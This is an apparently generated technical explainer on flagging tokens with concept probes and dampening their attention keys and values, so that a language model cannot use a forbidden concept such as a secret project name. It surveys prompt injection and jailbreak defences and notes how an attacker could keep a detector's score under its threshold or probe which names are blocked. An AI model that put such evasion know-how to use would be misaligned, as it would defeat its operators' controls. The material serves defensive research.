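# Dampening attention keys and values at tokens flagged for a forbidden concept

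## How attention carries a concept between tokens, and where the intervention acts

Dampening attention keys and values limits how a language model uses part of its input without removing it. Software reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and scores each token, or fragment of text, for a forbidden concept. Where the score exceeds a threshold, the software shrinks or blocks what the model can carry from that token to later ones. Researchers have studied the pieces of this method separately, some as tools for understanding models and some as defences against misuse.

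For example, a company might give a model a document that opens with "Our secret project has the name Larkspur," followed by several paragraphs about canteen hours and parking permits, and then the question "Which flower shares its name with our secret project?" The company wants the model's help with the canteen and parking, but doesn't want it to use the name. Without any intervention, a capable model answers "larkspur". That answer depends on one word far back in the prompt, so information has to travel from that word to the end of the question, where the model starts to write.

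### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Larkspur" may well be split into "Lark" and "spur". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. After the final layer, the residual stream at the last position encodes the model's prediction of the next token.

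In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position using only that vector's contents. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) treats the computation as a graph, with token states as nodes and the model's operations as edges. Attention supplies every edge from one token to another, so information about the name can reach the question only through attention, possibly in several steps.

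### Queries, keys and values

An attention block consists of heads that work in parallel. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, or 5,120 in all. Each head uses a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them vectors computed from the residual stream. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and those before it. When a key matches well, the head passes the value from that key's token to the current token.

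To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every available token, which gives a match score for each pair. The softmax function converts these scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, so the output at position *i* is the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ over the available positions *j*. After one more matrix multiplication, this output is added to the residual stream of token *i*. Researchers describe this process as one token "reading" another.

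*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the process with the phrase "A scared, winged creature". A head's query at "creature" matches the keys of the adjectives, and the head adds their values to the state at "creature". The model then assigns a higher probability to a verb such as "fly" or "huddle" than to one such as "debate".

Keys govern how much one token reads from another, and values govern what it reads. Neither has an effect alone. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) artificially inserted concepts into a model's activations and traced how certain heads responded. A large change in the keys or values did not necessarily produce a large response, because the effect also depended on the query and the attention weights. The strength of a concept can also change those weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*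 (2026) found that inserting concepts more strongly made the end of the prompt attend more to the tokens that held them, for several layers before the effect faded.

A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Information about "Larkspur" can therefore reach the full stop after the name, every word about the canteen and every word of the question, but not the words "Our secret project has the name", which come before it. Ferrando and Voita's decomposition treats each pairing of a head with an earlier token as a separate channel, so in Llama-3.3-70B each later token has 5,120 direct channels to the token "spur" alone.

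### The cache of keys and values

Models process all the prompt's tokens in parallel during prefill, then generate the answer one token at a time during decoding. Because of the causal mask, a new token never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software can store those keys and values in a KV cache and look them up at each decoding step.

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cached state of each token depends on everything before it. A stretch of text can therefore influence later output in two ways. A new token can attend to the stretch directly, or it can attend to a relay position, which is a token in between whose own state was computed by attending to the stretch. If the canteen paragraph mentions "the project team", for example, the state at "project" may already include the name.

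*Latent Introspection* (2026) isolates the cache's role in carrying a concept between tokens. The researchers added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it built the cache for a first exchange. They removed the vector before asking the model, in a second turn, whether anyone had inserted a concept. The text of the first exchange did not reveal the concept, so anything the model detected had to come from the stored keys and values.

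### Concept directions and probes

To flag a token, the software needs a number that rises when the concept is present. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) gives the standard definition of the concept score as the dot product *s* = **d** · **x**, where **d** is a unit vector in the concept's direction and **x** is the token's residual stream. This score is the length of **x** along **d**. For every concept and model it examined, the paper also reports attention heads that use **d** in matching queries to keys and write back along it. These heads copy the concept from token to token, which makes them a natural target for dampening.

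Researchers can obtain a concept's direction in several ways. The method in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about [concept]". A linear probe instead learns the direction from labelled examples. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained a probe for each layer on prompts that evoke a concept and closely matched prompts that leave it out. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability.

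These scores depend on context as well as spelling. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows token-by-token deception scores for two texts that differ only in the persona set at the start, one deceptive and one honest. Any difference between the scores on the shared words must come from context. This helps the company because a good direction for the project would score "larkspur" high in the memo and low in a gardening column. But a neighbouring word such as "project" could also cross the threshold, so we would need to measure how reliably a threshold picks out the right tokens.

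### The intervention step by step

1. Before deployment, the operator collects examples of the forbidden concept, derives a direction or trains a probe, and chooses a layer and a threshold.
2. The model processes the prompt up to the chosen layer, and the software reads the residual stream at every position.
3. The software computes a concept score for each token.
4. It compares each score with the threshold and flags the tokens above it. In the example these should be "Lark" and "spur".
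5. In chosen heads and layers, it multiplies a flagged token's key, its value, or the attention weights that later tokens give it by a factor below 1. A weight of zero is a full block, or attention knockout: the later token can no longer read the flagged one directly in that head.
6. The model continues through its remaining layers and begins to answer. The software scores each new token too, because if the model writes "Larkspur" itself, that word enters the cache and becomes readable in turn.

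A score taken after layer 20 comes too late to affect attention in layers 1 to 20, which has already carried information from the name to the full stop, the canteen paragraphs and the question. The operator can take the score earlier, but the model may not yet have combined "Lark" and "spur" into the concept of a project. The operator can also run the prompt twice, first to find the tokens and then with the block in place from the first layer, which roughly doubles the prefill compute.

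### Choices in the design

Reducing a token's value, match score or key has different effects. Shrinking the value reduces the content the token contributes without changing the attention weights. Lowering the match score before the softmax also reduces that content, but it shifts attention to other tokens because the weights must add up to 1. Shrinking the key pulls the match score towards zero, which lowers the token's weight if the score was positive and raises it if the score was negative.

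Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Knowledge Packs* (2026), which steers a model by editing its cache, found that adding together keys rotated for different positions "produces garbage", so it edited only values. Multiplying a key by a constant avoids this problem because it changes the key's length but not its rotation. However, in Llama-3.3 and many other models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so editing a stored vector affects all of them, whereas editing the weights can target a single head.

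The factor can reduce a flagged token's influence or remove it entirely. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each head a learned gate for untrusted text, to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email for a model to follow. A gate near 1 lets the head attend to that text normally, and a gate near 0 blocks it almost completely. A complete block is equivalent to adding minus infinity to the match score, which is also how the causal mask works. Partial dampening does less harm than a complete block when a token is flagged by mistake, but it lets more of the forbidden concept through when the flag is correct.

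Blocking attention can damage the answer, and *LayerCake* (2025) relies on this. To provoke errors, it blocks attention to meaning-bearing tokens in any middle layer where the total attention on them passes a threshold. It then uses those errors as a contrast when the model picks its next word.

An operator must also decide how many attention heads to dampen. Dampening all of them blocks the most routes by which the concept can reach other tokens, but it also removes everything else those tokens could have read from the flagged token, including harmless facts such as the existence of a project. Shilov and colleagues argue for intervening selectively, so that heads that follow instructions can lose access to untrusted text while other heads still process it. Some evidence from image generation suggests that attention to a concept is concentrated enough for this to work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues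 (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, measured how strongly each head of the image generator FLUX attended to the word for an object in the prompt, and found that the top 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total.

Rescaling an attention head's whole output affects everything the head reads, not only the tokens that carry a concept. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), rescales the whole output of 20% of the heads by default. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) applies a single factor to the set of attention heads most tied to a concept. Both methods therefore affect the parking permits as well as the project name.

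### During reading or after reading

With removal during reading, the dampening is already active when the model processes the tokens after the flagged one. In the affected heads and layers, tokens in the canteen paragraphs and the question then receive a weakened "Larkspur" signal or none, so the relay positions have less information to pass on.

Removal after reading happens once the model has processed those later tokens. The operator may learn only then that the name was secret, and dampen or delete its cache entries. This can be done with little overhead. *LoopGuard* (2026) discards cache entries in the middle of an answer when it detects that the model is repeating itself, and *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes a model's behaviour by adding to the stored keys and values once, after prefill.

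Deleting an entry stops new tokens from attending to it, but does not remove the information that earlier tokens have already taken from it. In the example, the question is part of the prompt, so by the end of prefill its tokens have attended to the name and the model has computed its prediction for the first token of the answer. Deleting "Larkspur" then cannot change that prediction unless the software runs the last token again. If the question had arrived later, as a separate message, its tokens could still have picked up the name from relay positions. Any remaining dependence of the output on the flagged content is called leakage. According to Li and colleagues, exact removal requires processing all the later tokens again without the offending text, and the amount of computation grows with the length of what follows it.

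### Why not delete, refuse or subtract?

Asking the model to ignore the name is the simplest approach, but it gives little assurance that the model stops representing the name internally. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* reports that a concept stays above its baseline level in later layers even when the prompt tells the model not to think about it.

Deleting flagged text is more thorough than dampening it, because no information can leak from words the model never sees. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses attention patterns to detect injected tokens, then removes them from the text. But deletion makes a wrongly flagged word unavailable for every purpose, and sometimes the model needs the text for one purpose but not another. For example, a model that summarises an email has to read a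 hidden instruction in order to report it, but must not carry it out. Dampening keys and values only in selected heads is an attempt to let the model read the instruction without following it.

Refusal acts on the whole request. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examines a design in which a probe on the prompt's final token controls whether a separate component that produces refusals switches on. In the Larkspur case, a refusal would protect the name, but the company wouldn't get its answer about parking. Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps with outside tools. In *ICON*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to refusal for agents because one refusal can end a legitimate task halfway through.

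The intervention most similar to dampening is subtracting a concept direction from the residual stream. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) does this during prefill, subtracting a direction linked to obeying injected instructions from every token that a tool returns. Subtraction changes the token's own state, which affects both its later processing in the MLPs and what other tokens read from it, but it removes only the component along the chosen direction. Dampening weakens everything the token passes to other tokens, whether related to the concept or not, without changing the token's own state. *CounterSteer*'s edit is also always on, so an attacker has no detector to evade. If an intervention uses a threshold, an attacker can avoid it by keeping the detector's score just below that threshold.

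### The nearest published systems

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no published system that flags tokens in a language model by thresholding a residual-stream concept score and then dampens their keys or values, though several systems have most of these parts.

*ICON* is the closest method in a language model. Its detector looks for attention that has collapsed onto a few tokens, a pattern its designers associate with successful prompt injection. When the detector fires, the system multiplies the largest attention weights in selected heads by a factor below 1. However, the detector classifies the model's whole output, and the system reduces the influence of the tokens that drew the most attention, regardless of their meaning. *Heads of Security* adjusts attention token by token, but it relies on outside labels, such as "this came from a web page", and computes no concept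 score. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) does use the model's internal state to flag tokens, but it doesn't change attention. In models that write by gradual denoising, it flags positions whose internal state is closer to a harmful average than to a safe one, then revises the tokens at those positions.

Zhang and colleagues combine a concept score, a threshold and an attention edit in one system for image generators. They describe each word of the prompt by how strongly the emerging image attends to it in each of FLUX's 1,368 heads, and compare that profile with stored profiles of risky and safe concepts. A word whose profile is closer to the risky ones scores above zero, and the system lowers that word's match scores in proportion, head by head. Unlike in the Larkspur prompt, the concept score comes from attention weights, not the residual stream. The setting also differs, because an image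 generator uses the same words again at every denoising step, while a language model normally processes its prompt once and keeps the result.

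## Calculations: what scaling does to a head, and which routes stay open

### One head, four edits

The attention formula gives the exact effect on a single head of scaling a flagged token's value, key or attention weight, or of blocking the token completely. Take a head at the question mark that ends the Larkspur prompt, and treat "spur" as the only flagged token. The head's output **o** is a weighted sum of values, so it splits into the contribution of "spur" and the contribution of all the other tokens:

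**o** = *a* · **v** + (1 − *a*) · **u**

Here *a* is the attention weight on "spur", **v** is its value, and **u** is the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by the attention they receive. The weight depends on the match score, or logit, *s*, which is the dot product of query and key divided by a constant:

*a* = eˢ / (eˢ + *R*)

*R* is the sum of the same exponential over the other tokens.

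Multiplying the value by a factor *c* changes the output to *c* · *a* · **v** + (1 − *a*) · **u**. This shrinks the flagged token's contribution and leaves the others unchanged. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) sets *c* = 0 to measure how much one token depends on another. It edits the value rather than the input because changing the input would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. Multiplying the attention weight by *c* after the softmax, without adjusting the other weights, has the same effect within that head.

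Multiplying the key by *c* multiplies the logit by *c*, so the new weight is eᶜˢ / (eᶜˢ + *R*).

The operator can also multiply the flagged token's weight by *c* and then renormalise the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The flagged token's weight becomes *c* · *a* / (1 − *a* + *c* · *a*). Adding log *c* to the token's logit, which lowers it when *c* is below 1, gives the same result.

A full mask sets the logit to minus infinity. The weight on "spur" is then exactly 0 and the head outputs **u**, which we can write in terms of the original output:

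**u** = (**o** − *a* · **v**) / (1 − *a*)

*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows that a mask of minus infinity before the softmax is equivalent to zeroing the weight afterwards and renormalising. Engineers use the same formula when they discard cache entries to save memory. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) and *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) estimate the effect of discarding a token from the change in the head's output, which has size *a* / (1 − *a*) times the distance between **v** and **o**. As Bilal and colleagues point out, a token with a high attention weight is important only if its value also differs from what the head was already producing. Attention weights alone are therefore a poor guide to how much of the name a head passes on.

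### A worked example

Suppose "spur" has a logit of 2 and the head can attend to two other tokens, with logits of 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, so "spur" gets 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665 of the attention. The table shows how each edit changes the weight on "spur" when its logit is 2 and when it is −2.

| Edit to the flagged token | Weight if its logit is 2 | Weight if its logit is −2 |
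|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.035 |
| Value scaled by any factor | 0.665 | 0.035 |
| Weight halved, then renormalised | 0.498 | 0.018 |
| Key halved | 0.422 | 0.090 |
| Key zeroed | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Full mask | 0 | 0 |

Only the mask brings the weight to zero. Halving the weight reduces it to 0.333, but renormalising then raises it to 0.498.

The mask also roughly triples the weights of the other two tokens, from 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.731 and 0.269. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes this as a structural constraint of the softmax: because the weights must add up to 1, a head can't lower all of them at once, even when no token deserves much attention. If the head had given 99% of its attention to "spur", masking would multiply every other weight by 100, and the head would pass on irrelevant content at full strength. Zeroing the value avoids this because the other tokens keep their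 original weights. The head's output becomes (1 − *a*) · **u**, about a third of what the mask would produce in the example.

### Why a smaller key can attract more attention

Zeroing a token's key sets its logit to 0. The token stays in the softmax, where it contributes e⁰ = 1 and gets the same weight as any other token whose logit is 0. This reduces the token's weight if its logit was 2, but increases it sixfold, from 0.035 to 0.212, if its logit was −2. The weight approaches zero only as the logit goes to minus infinity. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) uses a general form of this result, that softmax attention gives every unmasked token a weight above zero.

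Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) found the same property while building AtMan, a tool that explains a model's predictions. The tool suppresses one input token at a time by multiplying its logits by 0.1 in every head and layer, then measures how much the prediction suffers. In the worked example, this would lower the weight from 0.665 to 0.247. They note in the appendix that even a factor of 0 leaves some attention in place, and that adding the logarithm of the factor would be more natural. They found that version better in principle for hand-picked factors, but it didn't give their best results when they suppressed groups of similar tokens together.

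A token can have a negative logit and still get most of the attention, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Subtracting 3 from all three logits in the example gives "spur" a logit of −1 but doesn't change the weights, so "spur" still gets 0.665 of the attention. Halving its key now raises that weight to 0.766, and zeroing the key raises it to 0.844, so two heads with identical attention patterns can respond to the same edit in opposite ways.

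Negative logits appear to be common in real models. Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* that the tokens with the shortest keys tend to receive the most attention. The pattern held in most layers of Llama-2-7B but was weaker in the first two and in some middle layers. A version of the model adapted for long inputs still had 99% accuracy at finding a fact in a long text after they dropped the half of the cache with the longest keys, but scored close to zero when they kept only the longest keys.

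*Q-Filters* (Godey, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why shortening a key can raise its attention weight, which a correlation across tokens doesn't prove. In each head examined, queries lean towards one shared direction, and a key's average logit across queries is roughly proportional to its projection on that direction. In the "vast majority" of heads the keys point the opposite way, so the average logit is negative and shrinking the key raises it. Individual queries can differ from this average. The query from a question about the project's name, for example, may match the key of "spur" well enough to make the logit positive. Shrinking the key would then reduce attention from that query while increasing it from many others, including those of relay positions.

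*Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) adds that key lengths in Qwen2.5-7B vary widely within a layer and grow substantially with depth. Since the logit is proportional to the key's length, scaling keys by a single factor shifts logits by different amounts in different layers. Subtracting a fixed amount from the logit is more predictable, because it lowers the weight whatever the logit's sign. *Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (2024) builds subtraction into the model. Tokens can penalize earlier tokens, and the model subtracts the accumulated penalties from those tokens' logits before the softmax.

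### What a shrunken value still carries

Scaling down a value always reduces its contribution but leaves its direction unchanged, so the content is weaker and otherwise intact.

Suppose the model has to choose among ten flower names. The value of "spur" would add 4 to the final score of "larkspur" if the head read it at full weight, and the other nine names score 0. The head in the worked example passes on 0.665 of that, or 2.66, which gives "larkspur" a probability of 61%. If the software scales the value by 0.1, the contribution drops to 0.266 and the probability to 12.7%. Each of the other names gets 9.7%, so "larkspur" is still the most likely answer. A model that always picks the most likely word would still reveal the name, and if the model samples its words at random, someone could recover the name by asking many times. Any factor above zero keeps "larkspur" first as long as nothing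 else favours another flower.

Later layers can also amplify what remains of the dampened content. Most language models normalise each vector before a layer uses it, usually with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the typical size of its entries. If a whole vector is multiplied by 0.1, this division cancels the factor almost entirely. In practice, the dampened content arrives mixed with other content, and normalisation rescales the whole mixture, so the flagged share stays smaller than it would be without dampening.

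How much smaller depends on the attention pattern. If a head gives "spur" 99% of its attention and the software scales the value by 0.1, the head's output is 0.099 · **v** + 0.01 · **u**. If **v** and **u** have similar lengths, the flagged part is still about ten times as large as the rest. In a model that normalises this output before adding it to the residual stream, the dampening would almost disappear. A standard model adds the output to what the question mark's residual stream already contains, so the name's signal does become weaker. An MLP or another head that responds strongly to that direction can still restore it.

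### Complications in real architectures

The formulas describe a plain attention head. Several common design choices change where an operator can apply them.

When a model rotates keys and queries by position, the logit also depends on the distance between the two tokens. *TriAttention* (2026) expresses the expected logit as a sum of waves in that distance. The same key can therefore have a positive logit with a nearby query and a negative logit with a distant one. Shrinking the key would lower the nearby query's attention weight on it and raise the distant query's.

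Go and Park note that in most open models, several heads share one stored key. A similar conflict then arises between heads, because each head has its own query and a smaller key can reduce attention in one head while increasing it in another.

Some models normalise keys. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from DeepSeek, describes an RMSNorm applied to the stored entries just before attention. If an entry is scaled before that step, the normalisation cancels the factor. Each entry also serves as both key and value, so an operator who edits it can't scale one without the other.

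Compression raises a harder problem, because a token may no longer have its own cache entry. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) distinguishes designs that only store a shorter vector for each token, which leaves roughly one entry per token to edit, from DeepSeek-V4, which also merges neighbouring tokens. One of DeepSeek-V4's attention types compresses the sequence by a factor of four, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, and each entry draws on two adjacent blocks, so "spur" would contribute to two entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 20 of the 41 long-range attention layers in the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read a cache compressed by 128 to 1. Masking the entry that contains "spur" in those layers would also hide 127 other tokens, perhaps the entire paragraph about the canteen.

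An operator could in principle remove the name before the software builds the merged entry. DeepSeek-V4 merges tokens with a softmax-weighted sum, so setting the compression score of "spur" to minus infinity would leave it out of the merged entry, just as a mask leaves it out of a head's output. The software would also have to mask the token in a separate store of recent, uncompressed entries that each layer reads alongside the merged ones.

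Attention sinks are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, such as the start-of-text marker. Devoto and colleagues found very short keys on that marker and on full stops. Sinks may contribute little content. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) cites earlier evidence that models sometimes give high weights to frequent, uninformative words with small value vectors. If the detector flags the full stop after "Larkspur" and that full stop acts as a sink, masking it would shift a large share of attention to other tokens. DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which acts like a sink whose value vector is zero. The masking formula still holds, and the constant absorbs part of the attention freed by masking.

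Some models don't use attention in every layer. Mamba models, for example, compress earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size, so there is no list of keys and values to mask. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tried to subtract one token's contribution from that state and found it difficult, partly because a nonlinear step has already mixed the token with its neighbours. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) later applied a form of knockout to two generations of Mamba and saw effects similar to those in transformers. Blocking can therefore work in such layers, but the guarantee that a blocked token contributes exactly zero doesn't automatically carry over from attention.

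### Routes through a small network

A perfect mask on one head closes only one route. To count the routes, we can use a network with three layers and three tokens: "spur", then "canteen", then the question mark from which the model starts its answer. Each token has a state after every layer, as in Ferrando and Voita's graph. Information about the name starts at "spur" and must reach the question mark by the end of layer 3. In each layer, it can stay at its current token through the residual stream or move to a later token through attention. The table lists the six possible routes, showing where the information is after each layer.

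| Route | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Open if blocking starts in layer 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | question mark | question mark | question mark | Yes |
| B | "spur" | question mark | question mark | No |
| C | "spur" | "spur" | question mark | No |
| D | "canteen" | question mark | question mark | Yes |
| E | "canteen" | "canteen" | question mark | Yes |
| F | "spur" | "canteen" | question mark | No |

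Routes A, B and C are direct reads. Routes D, E and F go through "canteen", so they stay open if the operator stops the question mark from reading "spur" in every layer but leaves "canteen" alone.

Each move can also use any head in its layer. With 64 heads per layer, there are 3 × 64 = 192 direct routes and 3 × 64² = 12,288 relay routes. Not counting heads separately, the name can take 80 direct paths and 3,160 relay paths through an 80-layer network with one token in between. With 100 tokens in between, there are 316,000 paths that use exactly one relay.

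### Heads and relay positions

Ungated heads leave the most obvious gap. If the operator blocks "spur" in 13 of the 64 heads in each layer, the other 51 still read it at full strength. The small network then has 153 direct routes and 9,792 relay routes. Blocking removes the same fraction of each, about a fifth, because every route leaves "spur" exactly once.

This also limits partial dampening. Suppose the software scales the value of "spur" by 0.1 in every head and layer, and the attention weights stay the same. Each route then weakens by a factor of 10 where it leaves "spur", but no further, because the relay tokens pass on what they hold at full strength. Dampening in more layers covers more routes, but the reductions don't multiply with depth.

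Lee and Clark give an upper bound that behaves in the same way. It limits how much a small change in one token's state can alter a later token's state, using the product of the matrices *I* + *A* over the layers in between. *A* holds the attention weights and *I* stands for the residual stream. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each path, direct or indirect. Scaling everything that leaves "spur" by 0.1 scales its entry in the product by 0.1. The true influence may be far smaller than the bound.

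Counting paths also ignores differences in their importance. Ferrando and Voita expect only a small part of the graph to matter for any one prediction. Their method starts at the final state of the last token, works backwards, and keeps only the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold. An operator could use it to choose which heads to dampen. But it measures importance while every route is open. A route that contributes little next to a strong direct read could still be enough to reveal the name once that read is gone.

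Relay positions are hard to control individually. Lee and Clark explain that a token can attend less to a relay, but it can't exclude only the information the relay absorbed from "spur". Suppressing "canteen" to hide the project's name would also hide the canteen. Selective attention suggests that relaying is routine. The method relies on an earlier observation that it is often useful for a token to mask another after absorbing its contents, when the original entry matters less.

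Researchers who use knockout to study models take precautions against this. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks attention in two layers rather than one "to avoid information leakage across positions". *Back to the Question* (2026), which examines how irrelevant images mislead models that process images and text, compares a narrow block with a wide one. The narrow block stops text tokens from reading the distracting images. The wide block stops every token outside those images from reading them, so a relevant image that comes later can't pass their information on to the text tokens. Both blocks apply only within a chosen band of layers, which suits a study of where information flows but would leave gaps in a defence.

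### Routes that don't start at the flagged token's cache entry

Blocking all attention to "spur" does not block other tokens with the same content. The memo may repeat the name in a form that the detector misses, such as a misspelling, a translation or "the flower project". If the detector flags "spur" but not "Lark", the model can probably predict the rest of the name. Deiseroth and colleagues report this weakness in their own tool. Suppressing a single token works when the relevant information occurs only once, but often fails when it is redundant. Images are the clearest case, because an object usually covers several patches and each patch becomes a separate token. They therefore suppress every token whose initial vector is similar enough to the target's, which gave better explanations of image content than suppressing tokens one by one. This method would catch repeated words but could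 miss a paraphrase such as "the flower project", which may share no individual word with the name.

The flagged token's own residual stream is another route. A model predicts each next token from the state at the current position, which already contains the current token. If the prompt ends with "The project is called Lark", the model predicts "spur" from the state at "Lark", and blocking later tokens from reading "Lark" has no effect on that prediction. During generation, each token the model writes also contributes to one prediction before any later token could read it from the cache. To prevent that, the operator would have to edit the residual stream or filter the output.

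The model may also know the forbidden content from its training. This shouldn't happen with Larkspur, which is a private name, but an operator can't hide a public fact by blocking the sentence that states it. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) studied prompts that contradict what GPT-2 XL had learned in training. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the contradicting word in the prompt could make the remembered answer more likely. Dampening a token can therefore make the model more likely to state the fact as it learned it in training.

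### What a complete block guarantees

Blocking every later token's access to "spur" in every head and layer closes all the attention routes from that token. Before layer 1, the vector at each later position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. In layer 1, the later tokens attend only to themselves and other tokens that hold nothing from "spur", so their new states can't depend on it. The same argument applies to each later layer. In Lee and Clark's bound, the entry that links "spur" to the question mark becomes zero.

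If the block covers both "Lark" and "spur", replacing "Larkspur" with any other two-token name that the detector flags in the same places would leave the model's answer exactly the same.

The conditions in that sentence matter because the gap itself may be informative. Later tokens keep their original positions, so the model may detect that two tokens are missing. If only two names are plausible and they differ in length, the size of the gap could show which one was hidden. The flags also depend on the content, so someone who can add text to the prompt could try different flower names and look for signs of which ones the software blocks. The model can also still read "Our secret project has the name" with nothing after it, and the question reveals that the name is a flower. The model may then guess the name or tell the user that someone has hidden it.

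Renumbering the later tokens would hide the length of the gap, and the effect on those tokens would then be the same as deleting the word from the prompt. This is a difficulty for the whole approach, since the reason to dampen a token instead of deleting it was to let some heads keep using it. But each head that keeps access is a possible route for the name.

### Flagging too late, and the second pass

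In the small network, a flag computed after layer 1 takes effect only in layer 2. It closes routes B, C and F, but by then the name has already moved from "spur" along routes A, D and E.

Larger networks make the problem worse for relays than for direct reads. If the flag arrives after layer 20 of 80, 25% of direct paths stay open, compared with 44% of paths with one relay and 58% of paths with two, because information that leaves the token early has more layers left to relay it. These are shares of paths, not of information. The actual loss depends on the depth at which a given model reads the token, which only knockout experiments can measure.

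Running the prompt twice, with the block in place from layer 1 the second time, closes these early routes. The first pass can stop at the detector's layer, so a detector at layer 20 of 80 adds only about a quarter to the prefill compute instead of doubling it. The software can also reuse the states of all tokens before the first flagged one, because the causal mask stops the block from affecting them. This saves little compute in the Larkspur memo, where the name comes near the start.

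The saving is smaller in some recent designs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which most prompt tokens skip most of the computation in the upper 20 layers. Those layers build their long-range keys and values from the states after layer 20, so a flag computed there can still edit everything the upper half would read from "spur" at long range. But the tokens after the name have already read from it in the lower half, and their own states carry that information into the upper half. Running the lower half again would repeat nearly all of the prefill computation.

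The second pass can also make some of the flags unnecessary. In the first pass, "project" in the canteen paragraph may cross the threshold only because attention carried information to it from the name "Larkspur". Once the software blocks "Larkspur", "project" no longer contains the secret, and blocking it too removes harmless information. The operator could instead block only the earliest flagged token, run the prompt again and look for the next one, but this takes more passes.

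Text that the model writes doesn't need a second pass. During decoding, each token goes through all the layers before the next one starts, so the software can score a token at any layer and still block it from layer 1 onward for every later token. Processing the prompt one token at a time would also avoid the second pass, but would give up the parallel computation that makes prefill fast. A compromise is to process the prompt in chunks and flag tokens after each chunk. Only tokens in the same chunk as "Larkspur" could then attend to the name before the block takes effect, so the software would have to rerun only that chunk.

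## Measurements of the flag: whether a threshold finds the tokens that carry the concept

The calculations so far have assumed that the software flags the right tokens. If a token carries the concept but scores below the threshold, it stays fully readable, however strongly the flagged tokens are dampened. A harmless token that scores above the threshold loses influence for no benefit.

### Building a score

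The simplest score uses a difference of means. The operator runs the model on texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get the concept direction. In *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built directions this way for about 15,000 concepts, using more than 400,000 captioned images.

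The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Luo and colleagues took their negatives from the images and captions that matched the concept least. A "larkspur" direction built this way would separate larkspurs from lorries but might not separate them from other flowers.

Training a linear probe can take very little data. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) trained one probe per layer on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They had no labels for individual tokens, so they averaged the activations across each sentence, trained the probe on the averages, then applied it to single tokens. In a test with bananas as the forbidden concept, they paired "The scientific name for the banana plant is Musa" with a sentence of the same form about cats, so the probe would learn the topic rather than the sentence structure.

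A third option is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active features out of many thousands. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (*Don't Say It!*, 2026) used one to find features for the words forbidden in the game Taboo. They gave Google's Gemma 3 4B the Italian for "The forbidden word is", followed by the word, and picked the feature with the highest activation on any of the word's tokens. SAEs often have a cutoff of their own. In the design that worked best for Luo and colleagues, only the 64 strongest features stay active, so the feature for a faint forbidden concept can drop to zero just because other concepts are stronger.

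A concept dictionary approximates an activation as a weighted sum of many concept directions. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds the coefficients **z** by minimising ‖**h** − *D***z**‖² plus penalties that keep most coefficients at or near zero. Here **h** is the activation and the columns of *D* are the concept directions.

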